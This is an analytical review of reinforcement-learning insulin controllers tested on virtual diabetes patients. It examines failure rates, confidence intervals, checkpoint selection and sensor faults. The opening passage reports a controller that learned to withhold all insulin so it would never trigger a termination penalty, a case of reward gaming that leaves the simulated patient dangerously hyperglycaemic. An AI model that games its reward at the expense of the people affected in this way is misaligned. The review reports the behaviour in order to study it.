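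Adolescent#002 is the only one of Fox and colleagues' 30 simulated patients whose glucose stays below 1,000 mg/dL for ten days without any insulin, so a controller can avoid the penalty for this patient by never giving a dose. The controllers trained from scratch reliably learned to do that. Fox and colleagues attribute this to the penalty being so much larger than ordinary rewards that the network stopped exploring before it learned that moderate doses help. The patient spent 97% of the time above 180 mg/dL. In a real teenager, ten days without insulin would very probably cause ketoacidosis. None of this adds to the failure rate, because the patient's glucose never came near 5 mg/dL.

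The transferred controllers avoided the problem because they had already learned on another patient to give reasonable doses. With them, the same patient's glucose was high 39.2% of the time. For this second stage of training, Fox and colleagues dropped the penalty and added 100 points to the reward at every step. The reward is then positive whenever glucose is between about 36 and 570 mg/dL, so ending an episode normally lowers the total.

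### What brought the failure rate down

Fox and colleagues tested several of their design choices by removing them. Each comparison used a different group of patients, so the rows below can't be compared with one another.

| Design choice | Patients | Failure rate without it | Failure rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination penalty | 6 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Negative outputs mean no insulin | 1 child | 6.6% | 0% |
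| New meals and sensor errors in every training episode | 7 | 2.05% | 0.15% |

The penalty cut failures about twentyfold in a group that mixed ordinary patients with hard ones. The experiment can't establish that the controllers without the penalty had learned to kill their simulated patients to save points, because a large penalty also discourages carelessness with insulin. This would lower the failure rate even if no controller had ever gained from ending an episode. Without the penalty, 95.8% of episodes still passed, which fits the arithmetic above, in which a reasonably good controller gains nothing by ending an episode early.

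The second row covers how the network's outputs are converted to insulin doses. Half the output range is set aside for "no insulin", so an untrained network gives none about half the time, and a trained one can withhold insulin without having to hit an exact value. When Fox and colleagues shifted the range so that every output above the minimum delivered some insulin, one simulated child's failure rate rose from zero to 6.6%. A similar choice, matching the largest dose to each patient's needs, mattered less. Removing it in four difficult patients raised the median risk from 9.92 to 11.23.

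In the third comparison, the controllers trained repeatedly on the same meals and sensor errors did much worse on new ones. Most of that difference came from one patient, adult#009, who had the highest failure rate in experiment after experiment.

### The main results

The table gives the median over test episodes for the first three measures. Fox and colleagues report the number of failures only for the transferred controllers, but each method was tested on 9,000 episodes, so the other counts can be worked out exactly from the rounded percentages.

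| Controller | Risk | Time in range | Time below range | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Meals not announced** | | | | | |
| PID | 8.86 | 71.7% | 1.98% | 0.12% | 11 |
| Learned from scratch | 6.50 | 72.7% | 0.73% | 0.07% | 6 |
| Learned, transferred | 6.83 | 71.9% | 1.04% | 0.22% | 20 |
| **Meals announced** | | | | | |
| Basal-bolus | 8.34 | 71.1% | 2.60% | 0.26% | 23 |
| PID | 8.31 | 76.5% | 3.23% | 0.00% | 0 |
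| Learned | 4.24 | 77.1% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0 |
| **Full knowledge of the patient** | | | | | |
| Learned (oracle) | 3.58 | 78.8% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 1 |

Among the controllers that received no meal announcements, the one trained from scratch did best on all of these measures, partly because it acted faster. It gave most of its post-meal insulin within an hour of the meal, whereas PID took over 90 minutes, and late insulin causes lows after the meal has been absorbed. It also benefited more from routine. When Fox and colleagues gave one simulated adult identical meals at increasingly regular times, the learned controller's mean risk fell by 24% and PID's by 12%.

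When more controllers are compared, the number of failures and the time spent below 70 mg/dL rank them differently. PID with announced meals never failed, yet its patients spent a median of 3.23% of the time below 70 mg/dL, or 46 minutes a day. In a quarter of its episodes, the figure was at least 8.8%, which is over two hours a day and more than twice what the American Diabetes Association's goal allows. With the controller trained from scratch, the median was about ten minutes a day, but glucose fell below 5 mg/dL in six episodes. With the transferred controllers, patients also spent less time below 70 mg/dL than with ordinary PID, but there were almost twice as many failures.

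Time below range mostly reflects small, frequent errors, such as a correction that was slightly too large, while the failure rate counts only runaway overdoses. PID calculates its dose from three numbers by a fixed rule, so its errors tend to be small and similar from day to day. A neural network can behave well for months and then give a very large dose in response to an unusual run of readings. Someone choosing between the two controllers would want to know both figures, and might reasonably accept some extra time at 65 mg/dL to avoid a small chance of death.

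The basal-bolus result is a reason not to take the failure rates literally. The rule imitates an ideally careful person, yet it has the worst rate in the table, with 23 failures in 246 patient-years, or about 9 per 100. If real people who dose by this rule had the same rate, about six in ten would have their glucose fall below 5 mg/dL within ten years, and most of those would die of it. The real rate is nowhere near that high, probably because the simulated rule keeps giving background insulin however low glucose gets, and the simulated patients never eat sugar to correct a low. The other controllers' absolute rates are probably too high as well.

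The abstract reports that the median risk fell from 8.34 to 4.24 and the total time with low glucose from 4,610 days to 6. The risk figures compare the basal-bolus rule with the learned controller that received meal announcements, not with those that worked without them. The figure of 6 days conflicts with the paper's results. In a quarter of that learned controller's test episodes, patients spent at least 0.9% of the time below 70 mg/dL. Over 90,000 days, that quarter alone comes to roughly 200 days of low glucose, so the improvement is still large but can't be 99.8%.

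### From 20 failures to a yearly rate

The transferred controllers failed in 20 of 9,000 episodes, or 0.22%. Another 9,000 episodes would probably have given a somewhat different count, so the rate needs a margin of error. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14% to 0.34%. If the true rate were at the lower end, 20 or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, 20 or fewer would be equally rare.

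A rate per ten-day episode is hard to judge, because nobody wears a pump for ten days. Dividing the failures by the total simulated time gives a yearly rate:

20 failures / 90,000 days × 365 days ≈ 0.08 per year.

If the risk is the same every day, a patient has roughly an 8% chance of at least one failure in a year. Among 1,000 such patients, about 80 would have their glucose fall below 5 mg/dL. This yearly figure sounds alarming, although the same result seems negligible when reported as 0.22%.

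| Controller | Failures per 100 patient-years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basal-bolus, meals announced | 9.3 | 5.9 to 14.0 |
| Learned, transferred | 8.1 | 5.0 to 12.5 |
| PID | 4.5 | 2.2 to 8.0 |
| Learned from scratch | 2.4 | 0.9 to 5.3 |

The intervals for PID and for the controller trained from scratch overlap a lot. If the two were equally likely to fail, a split at least as uneven as 11 failures to 6 would still happen about a third of the time. Fox and colleagues write that the best results in their table differ from the next best with p < 0.001, but this can't be true of these two failure rates. The data don't show whether the learned controller is safer than PID.

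Fox and colleagues repeated the test of the transferred controllers with three-day episodes and found 5 failures, compared with 20 in ten-day episodes. They concluded that longer episodes have a higher failure rate. This is true per episode, but the rate per day barely changed, since three days is 30% of ten and 30% of 20 failures is 6. Longer episodes gave the controllers more time in which to fail, and there is no sign here that the controllers became more dangerous as an episode went on. Comparing failure rates between studies therefore requires knowing the length of the episodes. The same controller will look about ten times as safe when tested in one-day episodes as in ten-day episodes.

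### What no failures in twelve years can prove

Fox and colleagues then asked what they would have concluded from a smaller test of the transferred controllers. They counted failures in only the first five of the 100 test seeds and found none. With 30 patients and three training runs, those five seeds gave 450 episodes, or more than 12 years of simulated time, which is more than most studies of this kind would run.

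How high could the true rate be after such a result? If each episode fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use it for more than 30 cases. Some surgeons were claiming that their operations had no deaths or even no complications. The usual margin-of-error formula doesn't work here because it gives a margin of zero when there are zero events. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026)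 cites earlier advice from emergency medicine to use exact intervals or the rule of three instead.

For 450 episodes, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.67%, or about 24 failures per 100 patient-years. Twelve years without a failure therefore could not rule out a failure rate three times as high as this controller's true rate of 0.22%. Even at that true rate, 450 independent episodes would all pass 37% of the time, so the clean record was not unusual. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a researcher would need about 1,350 episodes.

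Fox and colleagues also reported results for only the best of the three training runs, chosen on validation data, because in practice someone would train several controllers for a patient and use the best. For controllers trained from scratch, the failure rate fell from 0.07% to zero. But choosing one run in three leaves 3,000 episodes, in which a rate of 0.07% would produce two failures on average, so there was about a 13% chance of seeing none even if the choice had made no difference. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the true failure rate at 0.1%, which is above the original 0.07%. The transferred controllers still failed in 0.13% of episodes after the same selection.

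### Failures that cluster in a few patients

All of these calculations assume that the 9,000 episodes are independent, which they are not. Each patient accounts for 300 episodes, 100 for each of three controllers, so a patient whose glucose is hard to control, or a controller with a systematic flaw, will produce repeated failures. The transferred controllers are also related to one another, because all of those for one age group started as copies of controllers trained on a single patient.

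Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview many people in each of a few villages. They correct for it with the design effect, which *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* gives as

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ measures how alike the observations within a cluster are. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent ones that would be equally informative about the average.

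If all 20 failures came from adult#009, an extreme case, that patient would fail in 20 of 300 episodes (6.7%) and have a 92% chance of at least one failure in a year. The other 29 patients would never fail, so the average rate of 0.22% would not be accurate for any patient. In this case ρ is about 0.065 and the design effect about 20, so the 9,000 episodes would estimate the average rate for patients in general no more precisely than 440 independent ones. The real failures were probably less concentrated, but adult#009's record suggests that they were far from evenly spread.

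*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) explains why putting that smaller number into the rule of three doesn't work. The corrected number describes how precisely a test measures an average. It doesn't determine the chance of seeing no failures, which also depends on how the failures are grouped. Two sets of outcomes with the same average and the same ρ can differ in that chance.

How failures are grouped among patients can greatly affect whether a test detects them. Suppose that 1% of all episodes fail in each of two populations. In the first, every patient has the same 1% risk, and a test of 30 patients with 300 episodes each is practically certain to find a failure. In the second, one patient in 100 fails every time and the rest never do. The same test then has a 74% chance of including no vulnerable patients and so finding no failures.

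For this second kind of danger, the rule of three should use the number of patients rather than episodes. PID with announced meals had no failures in 9,000 episodes. If those episodes were independent, its failure rate for these 30 virtual patients would be below about 0.03%. But as many as one in ten patients in general (3/30) could still belong to a type that the controller would harm. Testing it without a failure on the 300 virtual patients of the original UVA/Padova simulator would lower that limit to one in 100.

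## The same kind of controller tested again: final weights and faulty sensors

Emerson and colleagues built their own version of the soft actor-critic controller, SAC-RNN, and tested it on the same 30 virtual patients that Fox and colleagues used. It failed in 13.3% of test episodes, about 190 times the 0.07% rate of the controllers that Fox and colleagues trained from scratch. Much of the gap probably comes from which version of the trained network the researchers tested, a choice that papers often mention only in passing.

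### How far the two tests match

The two rates don't describe quite the same event or the same task.

| | Fox and colleagues | Emerson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin the network controls | All of it | Basal only (a formula gives the meal boluses) |
| What counts as failure | Below 5 mg/dL | Below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL |
| Version tested | The best in validation | The last one |
| Test episodes per method | 9,000 | About 270 |

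The difference in task makes the gap more puzzling. SAC-RNN had a formula to cover meals, so its closest match in the 2020 study is the learned controller with announced meals, which never failed. The wider limits could explain some of the gap. SAC-RNN left glucose above 180 mg/dL 61% of the time, so some of its failures may have been at the upper limit, which Fox and colleagues didn't count. Emerson and colleagues report only a combined rate for both limits.

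SAC-RNN may also have had much less training. Emerson and colleagues write that they trained each algorithm on the equivalent of 208 days of data, and elsewhere that they trained SAC-RNN "for the full duration". If that means 208 days, its training equalled just over ten of the 20-day rounds used in the 2020 study. When Fox and colleagues trained controllers from scratch and stopped at any point before round 50, more than 17% of test episodes failed, even though they chose the best version up to that point. Short training alone could therefore produce a rate like 13.3%.

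### Why the last version can be a bad one

Emerson and colleagues attribute the gap to which version of the controller was tested. They tested SAC-RNN's final weights, the numbers inside the network when training stopped. Fox and colleagues had saved a version after every training round, chosen among them with validation runs, and measured how much this selection mattered.

| Version put through the test | Failure rate |
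|---|---|
| The last one | Almost half |
| The one with the lowest average risk in validation | Nearly a fifth |
| The same, after discarding versions that took glucose below 30 or above 1,000 mg/dL | 0.07% |

The last version does badly because this kind of training doesn't improve a network steadily. With adult#009, performance rose on average over the early rounds but fell sharply several times. The last version is whatever state the network happens to be in when training stops.

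It is more surprising that the version with the lowest average risk still failed in nearly a fifth of episodes. The likely reason is again that a short disaster raises the average only slightly. If a version keeps the risk at 6.5 for five days and then gives a fatal overdose, its average rises only to about 7.1, so choosing by average risk would still favor it over a version that averages 8 and never endangers the patient.

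Discarding the versions that went below 30 mg/dL works much better. Ten days of validation is a single episode, so a version that fails in one episode out of five would pass 80% of the time. But a version that sometimes takes glucose below 5 mg/dL probably takes it below 30 more often, so a limit of 30 catches many versions that haven't yet failed.

Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure still doesn't find the safest version. Their transferred controllers had no failures before training on their own patient. The failure rate was 0.5% after five rounds of training and 0.22% by the end. Over the same training, the median risk fell from 10.31 to 6.83. Training improved everyday control but introduced a small chance of catastrophic failure, and a procedure that picks the version with the lowest risk will usually pick a trained one despite that chance.

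The later study's failure rates by age fit the idea that a few bad versions caused most of SAC-RNN's failures. It failed in 6.6% of episodes with adults, 13.3% with adolescents and 20% with children. Emerson and colleagues trained three controllers for each patient, or 30 per age group. These rates would result if two, four and six of the 30, respectively, failed every time and the others never did. The rates could have other causes, but if this one is right, choosing a different version of those 12 controllers might have removed the failures.

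### Which version would a patient get?

Emerson and colleagues argue that using the final weights is more realistic, because a controller in use would keep learning as the patient's life and body changed, with nobody there to pick out its best version. Choosing a version also requires testing the bad ones. Fox and colleagues validated each controller for ten days after each of 300 rounds, or more than eight simulated years per controller. This harms nobody in a simulator, but doing it on a real person would mean letting dangerous versions give insulin to find out that they were dangerous.

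Fox and colleagues have the better case when a controller stops learning before anyone wears it, because a company could train it in a simulator, test hundreds of versions there and sell the best. It would have no reason to sell the last version untested. But the version that does best on a virtual patient might not be the best for the person who buys the pump. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that earlier studies typically assume that patients respond in testing as they did in training.

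If the controller keeps learning while someone wears it, testing the final weights gives a more realistic estimate of its performance, but may still overestimate it. The wearer would use every version of the controller in turn, including those from the sharp falls in performance, and the final weights are only one of them. An engineer could reduce this danger by keeping the old version in use until a new one had passed a simulated test, which would bring back the kind of selection that Fox and colleagues used.

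Emerson and colleagues left the settings of the offline algorithms as published, because tuning them would have meant trying doses on the patient. They didn't apply this principle to the PID controller, which they tuned to each patient by trying many settings over ten simulated days and keeping the best. A real patient could not safely go through that either. PID therefore benefited from a selection step that SAC-RNN didn't have. The 13.3% is good evidence that SAC-RNN's training method is unstable, but much weaker evidence about the safety of the best controller it can produce.

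### What the offline controllers achieved

The study's main aim was to test whether a controller could learn from records alone. A characteristic problem with offline reinforcement learning is that the network's estimate of the reward that will follow a dose is a guess when the records contain nothing similar. Training then favours the doses with the highest estimates, which may be high only because the records contain no data to correct them. For example, if the PID controller that made the records never gave a large dose at 90 mg/dL, the records contain no direct evidence that such a dose is harmful.

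Emerson and colleagues tested three published algorithms that deal with this in different ways:

- Batch constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) trains an extra network to propose doses like those in the records, and the controller chooses among small variations on them.
- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) deliberately lowers the estimates for doses that the records don't contain.
- TD3-BC, whose last two letters stand for "behavioural cloning", rewards the controller for imitating the recorded dose as well as for raising the estimate.

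All three were compared with SAC-RNN and PID.

| Controller | Time in range | Time below range | Time above 180 mg/dL | Glucose variability | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 65.8% | 1.0% | 33.2% | 35.1% | 0.00% |
| CQL | 56.2% | 0.1% | 43.7% | 30.3% | 0.00% |
| TD3-BC | 65.3% | 0.2% | 34.5% | 33.3% | 0.00% |
| SAC-RNN | 34.9% | 4.1% | 61.0% | 29.6% | 13.3% |
| PID | 61.6% | 0.4% | 38.0% | 33.5% | 0.00% |

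TD3-BC had the best overall result. It kept patients in range for 3.7 percentage points longer than PID, or 53 minutes a day, with no more time below 70 mg/dL. The gain was largest in children, at 5.9 points, and smallest in adolescents, at 1.4. (Each age group has ten patients, so the three group averages should average out to the overall figure. They come to about 64.0% for TD3-BC and 60.2% for PID, which is lower than the table has it, but the gap between the two controllers is almost the same.)

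Emerson and colleagues acknowledge that TD3-BC may owe part of this gain to an estimate of the carbohydrate still to be absorbed, which PID's formula can't use. The strength of the PID baseline is also uncertain. In the 2020 study, PID with announced meals kept the same 30 virtual patients in range for a median of 76.5% of the time, well above any result in this table, but they also spent far more time below range. The meals and tuning differed between the studies, so TD3-BC's lead over this PID controller doesn't show that it would beat the 2020 one.

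The absence of failures is encouraging because Emerson and colleagues used the final weights here too, so TD3-BC avoided failures without anyone picking out a good version. Part of its safety presumably came from learning to stay close to a well-tuned PID controller, which also never failed in the tests.

The 0.00% failure rate comes from 270 episodes per method, a count inferred from the design of 30 patients, three controllers trained for each, and three test runs per controller. By the rule of three, no failures in 270 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to 3/270, or 1.1% per ten-day episode, which is about 41 failures per 100 patient-years. The transferred controllers in the 2020 study, which failed in 0.22% of episodes, would have had a 55% chance of no failures in 270 episodes.

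SAC-RNN's failure rates of 6.6%, 13.3% and 20% are consistent with a total of 270 episodes, since they correspond to 6, 12 and 18 failures in 90 episodes per age group, or 36 in all. But they are equally consistent with 12 failures in a total of 90 episodes, in which case the upper limit on TD3-BC's failure rate would be 3.3% rather than 1.1%. Both limits assume that the episodes are independent, and they apply only to these 30 virtual patients.

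### The worst controller had the steadiest glucose

SAC-RNN had the lowest glucose variability of the five controllers in the table. The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean. Doctors recommend keeping it below 36% because people with more variable glucose have more severe lows.

SAC-RNN scored well on variability partly because its patients' glucose was so high. If glucose typically strays 50 mg/dL from its mean, the coefficient of variation is 33% when the mean is 150 mg/dL and only 23% when the mean is 220. Emerson and colleagues add that patients with high glucose are closer to the level at which it settles by itself, so it moves less. Across the five controllers, the ranking by variability is almost exactly the reverse of the ranking by time in range. Time below range doesn't reveal SAC-RNN's problems either. At 4.1%, it is 0.1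 percentage points above the goal for most adults, so by this measure the controller seems to need only slight adjustment.

Time below range reflects little of the harm from a fatal overdose because the simulator stops soon afterwards. If glucose falls by 2 mg/dL a minute at the end of five well-controlled days, the patient spends only the last half hour, or 0.4% of the time, below 70 mg/dL.

If 13 out of 100 episodes end like this, and the patient spends 1% of the time below 70 mg/dL in the other 87, the average time below range is 0.92%. The 13 fatal episodes therefore make the controller look slightly safer. Pooling all the readings before calculating the percentage gives a similar 0.96%. Counting the five lost days in each failed episode as time below range would raise the average to 7.4%.

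Early termination also skews the later data. The patients whose glucose is hardest to control are likely to drop out first, so the readings from days eight to ten come mainly from patients whose glucose is easier to control. Failures at the upper limit are easier to see in the data, because glucose spends many hours above 180 mg/dL before reaching 1,000.

The total reward can avoid the problem if it includes the penalty for early termination. An average PID episode lost about 49,000 points in ten days, so the 100,000-point penalty for crossing a limit outweighs the points saved by stopping early. Percentages of time include no such penalty. Emerson and colleagues don't say how they treated the episodes that ended early, so SAC-RNN's figures may make it look better than it was. The comparison between TD3-BC and PID is unaffected because all of their episodes ran to the end.

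### Missing readings, wrong carbohydrate counts and false lows

Emerson and colleagues then tested TD3-BC and PID under several harder conditions. They report time in range and time below range for these tests, but not failure rates.

In one test, the sensor stopped reporting once or twice a day for up to 30 minutes. TD3-BC's time in range fell by 7.3 percentage points, or about 105 minutes a day, although readings were missing for at most an hour a day. It still stayed at least 2.8 points ahead of PID. The drop likely occurred because the researchers filled the gaps with the target glucose value, which TD3-BC couldn't distinguish from real readings. They had chosen that value so that PID wouldn't give a large dose without good data. They suggest clearly marking missing values, a simple fix for a problem that a test with a perfect sensor would not have revealed.

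Another test overstated the carbohydrate in every meal by an average of 20% or 40%, so the formula gave too much insulin. The larger error is realistic, as Emerson and colleagues cite a study in which about 82% of participants overestimated the carbohydrate in common foods, by 40% on average. With the 40% error, TD3-BC's patients spent 0.6 points less time below range than PID's, because TD3-BC could compensate for the oversized boluses by giving less basal insulin afterwards. As the overestimates grew, time in range went up for both controllers because the extra insulin flattened the peaks after meals, even though it also raised the patients' risk of lows.

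The third fault was a false low, which happens when someone lies on the sensor and squeezes the tissue around it. Once or twice a day, the reading was up to 30 mg/dL too low for up to half an hour. TD3-BC stayed at least 5.9 points ahead of PID. This is a mild test of safety because a controller gives less insulin when the reading is low, and withholding insulin for half an hour is unlikely to do serious harm.

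The largest increase in time below range came from poor training records. Emerson and colleagues trained TD3-BC on data from the PID settings that ranked 20th instead of first. It spent 4.7 percentage points less time below range than the PID controller it learned from. But compared with TD3-BC trained on the best records, its time in range fell by 13.2 points and its time below range rose by 8.1, to about twice the recommended limit. Real patients' pumps are rarely set as well as the best PID controller in a simulator, so this may be the most important of the tests for training on real records.

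### Sensor malfunctions and the 2020 controller

Chang, Krish and Rahmati (2024), in *Security Analysis of RL-Based Artificial Pancreas Systems*, tested the controller from the 2020 study under more serious sensor faults. Using the public code, known as RL4BG, they simulated a worst-case sensor failure and a longer-lasting error that was harder to notice. Either could come from an ordinary defect or from deliberate interference. They concluded that controllers of this kind "may be vulnerable to anomalous inputs". In an updated account, *On the Security of RL–Based Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2026), they drop the "may" and call for training methods that prepare a controller for bad readings.

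The finding is plausible given how the controller works. Without meal announcements, it uses only recent sensor readings and its own past doses, so it has no independent sign that a reading is wrong. Fox and colleagues trained it with ordinary sensor noise, which prepares it for small errors but not for a broken sensor. But PID, the older kind of controller, depends on the same sensor, so even if the learned controller is vulnerable to faults, it isn't necessarily more vulnerable than PID. To find out, researchers would have to test both under identical faults and report failure rates for each.

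Even rare sensor faults could cause more failures than the standard test measures. Suppose a serious fault occurs in one ten-day period out of 100, and half of those periods end in failure. The faults alone would produce a failure rate of 0.5%, about seven times the 0.07% that Fox and colleagues found with a working sensor. A real device could prevent some of these failures. Emerson and colleagues expect a learned controller to work best as one part of a larger system, with separate safeguards that identify harmful doses. To estimate such a system's failure rate, researchers would have to simulate the safeguards and faults together and know how often each fault occurs in real use.

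## Failure limits at 40 and 600, and at 70 and 200 mg/dL

Fox et al. and Emerson et al. counted an episode as failed only when glucose reached a level that hardly anyone could survive. Other researchers set the limits closer to normal. *G2P2C* (Hettiarachchi, Malagutti et al., 2024), from the Australian National University, used the simulated sensor's range, roughly 40 to 600 mg/dL. A group in Montreal ended episodes at 70 and 200 mg/dL, levels that many people with well-controlled diabetes cross on an ordinary day. A PID controller tuned to its patient lasted about 22 years per failure in Fox et al.'s test and about three and a half hours in the Montreal test.

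### Failure at the edge of the sensor's range

*Reinforcement Learning-based Artificial Pancreas Systems to Automate Treatment in Type 1 Diabetes* (Hettiarachchi, 2023), a doctoral thesis on the Australian work, gives medical reasons for both limits. Glucose of 40 or below is life-threatening and can cause major heart and brain problems. At 600 or above, a person may have a hyperosmolar hyperglycaemic state, an emergency that involves extreme dehydration. The limits are also practical, because a sensor on a real person would reach the end of its scale at about the same values. Doctors could therefore, in principle, count the same event in a clinical trial, which they could not do with a limit of 5.

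Hettiarachchi and colleagues used the ten virtual adults and ten virtual adolescents in simglucose. For each patient, they trained each algorithm three times and tested every resulting controller in 500 one-day episodes, a total of 30,000 simulated days per algorithm. The learned controllers received no meal announcements. For comparison, the researchers copied Fox and colleagues' basal-bolus rule, which receives each meal's carbohydrate content 20 minutes in advance.

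Hettiarachchi and colleagues' own algorithm, G2P2C ("glucose control by glucose prediction and planning"), extends proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is a standard method that improves a policy in small steps by removing the benefit of changing a dose's probability by more than about 10% in one round. G2P2C adds two phases to each round. In the first, the network learns to predict the patient's glucose five minutes ahead. In the second, which begins once the typical prediction error is below 15 mg/dL, the program simulates 50 possible half-hours from each recorded situation and shifts the policy towards the first dose of the best one.

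The planning phase is meant to catch short-term dangers that a controller trained for good long-run averages can miss. Its half-hour horizon is short for this purpose, because a dose has barely begun to act by then. The plan accounts for anything later only through the network's general estimate of future reward.

In 2025, Timms, Hettiarachchi and Suominen ran the same test on one more algorithm, TD3, in *Comparing Deterministic and Stochastic Reinforcement Learning for Glucose Regulation*. The table combines the results of the two papers. SAC is the soft actor-critic algorithm that Fox and colleagues used, and A2C is a simpler relative of PPO.

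| Controller | Adults: time in range | Adults: failure rate | Adolescents: time in range | Adolescents: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basal-bolus, exact carbohydrate counts | 71.0% | 0.39% | 71.4% | 0.00% |
| Basal-bolus, counts with human errors | 69.8% | 0.35% | 70.2% | 0.00% |
| G2P2C | 72.7% | 1.62% | 64.3% | 1.48% |
| PPO | 69.1% | 2.79% | 63.7% | 4.93% |
| A2C | 59.1% | 9.11% | 56.0% | 14.41% |
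| TD3 | 62.8% | 18.37% | 61.0% | 25.6% |
| SAC | 61.8% | 59.49% | 65.6% | 82.06% |

G2P2C failed less often than any other learned controller, but these failure rates are per day. An adult with a 1.62% chance of failure each day would have about six failures a year. Hettiarachchi calls even infrequent failures of this kind unacceptable in a high-risk medical device because they could kill.

The abstract of the 2024 paper reports that G2P2C outperformed the basal-bolus rules in adults. That is true of time in range, where G2P2C led the rule with exact counts by 1.7 percentage points, or 24 minutes a day. The difference is statistically significant, but its effect size of 0.09 is below the paper's threshold of 0.1 for a small effect. G2P2C also failed about four times as often as that rule. Hettiarachchi and colleagues acknowledge in their results that the learned controllers had higher failure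 rates than standard treatment. The comparison puts G2P2C at a disadvantage because it had to detect the start of meals itself. On their code page, RL4H's *G2P2C*, the developers write that existing methods "perform very well" without such handicaps.

The two groups used nearly the same basal-bolus rule, so comparing their results gives a rough idea of how much the limits matter. With a limit of 5 mg/dL, Fox and colleagues counted 9.3 failures per 100 patient-years. With limits of about 40 and 600 mg/dL, the Australian figures come to about 71, nearly eight times as many. Part of the difference must have other causes, since the Australian tests left out children and used larger meals.

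### What 30,000 days can hide

The 1.62% for adults corresponds to 243 failed episodes. If the failures were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.4% to 1.8%, which is much narrower relative to the rate than any interval Fox and colleagues could calculate from 20 failures. But all 243 failures came from ten virtual patients and were probably not spread evenly among them.

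The total reward per patient gives some indication of which patients had failed episodes. A controller can earn up to one point per five-minute step, or 288 a day, and an episode that ends at noon loses well over 100. In five of the ten adults, G2P2C's total had a standard deviation of about 5 points or less, so those five can have had very few early failures. In Adult5 the standard deviation was 43 points, which suggests many early failures, compared with 27 points with plain PPO. Adult6 also had a larger spread with G2P2C than with PPO. The planning phase may therefore have lowered the average failure rate while making failures more common in two of the ten adults. Checking this would require the failure rate for each patient.

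The test days were also very similar. Training used random meals, but every test day had 40 grams of carbohydrate at 8:00, 80 at 13:00 and 60 at 20:00, and glucose always started between 110 and 130 mg/dL. Running this day 1,500 times per patient measures its failure rate very precisely, but is much less informative about a day with a skipped lunch. Each episode also ended at midnight, four hours after dinner, so the test would miss any low at 1:00 caused by a large correction dose at 22:00.

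Time in range can be misleading when many episodes end early. In adolescents, SAC failed in 82% of episodes but had the highest time in range of all the learned controllers. Its time in range covers only the hours before each failure. Total reward is a better measure because an episode earns no more points after it ends. SAC averaged 107 and G2P2C averaged 254. Hettiarachchi and colleagues write that G2P2C beat every other learning algorithm on time in range, but their own figures for adolescents contradict this.

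Time below range also revealed SAC's safety problem here, at about 13% in adolescents compared with 1% for G2P2C. It barely revealed the problem in Emerson and colleagues' ten-day test, because a final drop in glucose takes up a smaller share of a long episode.

These failure rates shouldn't be used to judge SAC in general. Hettiarachchi reports that SAC's learning was unstable and never settled in some patients, and the tests used the controllers as they were at the end of training. The last version of Fox and colleagues' SAC controller had also done far worse than a carefully chosen version.

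### A predictable controller that fails more often

Timms and colleagues wanted to know whether a controller that always gives the same dose in the same situation would be preferable to one that varies its doses at random. PPO is stochastic and draws each dose from a probability distribution, while TD3 is deterministic and calculates a single dose. Doctors and regulators might well prefer a deterministic controller, because they could work out why it gave a particular dose.

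TD3's doses were easier to follow. They changed smoothly and correlated strongly with the previous hour's glucose readings and doses, especially the most recent ones. PPO's correlations stayed within about ±0.3, and its insulin curve looked close to random. But TD3 failed in 18.37% of episodes with adults and 25.6% with adolescents, five to seven times as often as PPO. Timms and colleagues suggest that smooth dosing makes TD3 slow to react to sudden changes in glucose. They conclude that TD3 is easier to interpret but "did not typically outperform PPO", and that this makes it hard to judge which is safer and more suitable.

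Given these tests, that is too cautious. The two differ by only 3 to 6 percentage points in time in range, but a controller that brings one in four adolescents to a life-threatening glucose level within a day is unsafe, even if its doses are readable. The PPO and basal-bolus figures are identical to those in the 2024 paper, so only the TD3 results are new.

A developer can use a stochastic algorithm and still get predictable doses. Fox and colleagues, for example, switched off their controller's randomness for the tests. TD3 can also do much better. Emerson and colleagues' TD3-BC did so by imitating a well-tuned PID controller, although their failure limits were much wider.

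### Ending an episode at 70 or 200

A new patient can't wait years for a controller to learn by trial and error. To shorten the process, Basu, Kondrup and colleagues (*Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) grouped simglucose's virtual patients by how they respond to a small dose of insulin. They trained a glucose forecaster on one patient and used it as a starting point for another in the same group. The new patient's controller then learned from its own experience and from 45-minute forecasts.

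Each episode started with glucose between 100 and 170 mg/dL and ended when glucose fell below 70 or rose above 200. Basu and colleagues judge a controller by how long its episodes last and how many steps glucose spends between 100 and 150, and they report no failure rate. With adult#006, their controller lasted an average of 45.56 nine-minute steps, which is 410 minutes, or 6.8 hours. The table converts the other results in the same way and adds the share of that time glucose spent between 100 and 150.

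| Controller | adult#006 | adolescent#010 | child#010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basal-bolus | 3.5 hours (50%) | 3.1 hours (43%) | 2.9 hours (47%) |
| PID | 3.5 hours (50%) | 3.0 hours (44%) | 2.5 hours (45%) |
| Learned | 6.8 hours (52%) | 5.8 hours (46%) | 6.8 hours (51%) |

The learned controller at least roughly doubled the length of an episode. Basu and colleagues also report that it improved time in the target range, but they count the steps spent in range, and longer episodes have more steps. As a share of the episode, time between 100 and 150 mg/dL hardly changed in the adult and the adolescent.

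The reward may explain this. The controller gains 10 points for a step between 100 and 150 mg/dL, can lose 1 for a step outside that range, and loses 100 for crossing a limit. Basu and colleagues then rescaled the reward to run from 0 to 1. If they did so linearly, a step outside the target still earns about 0.9 points, so nearly all of the reward comes from keeping the episode going.

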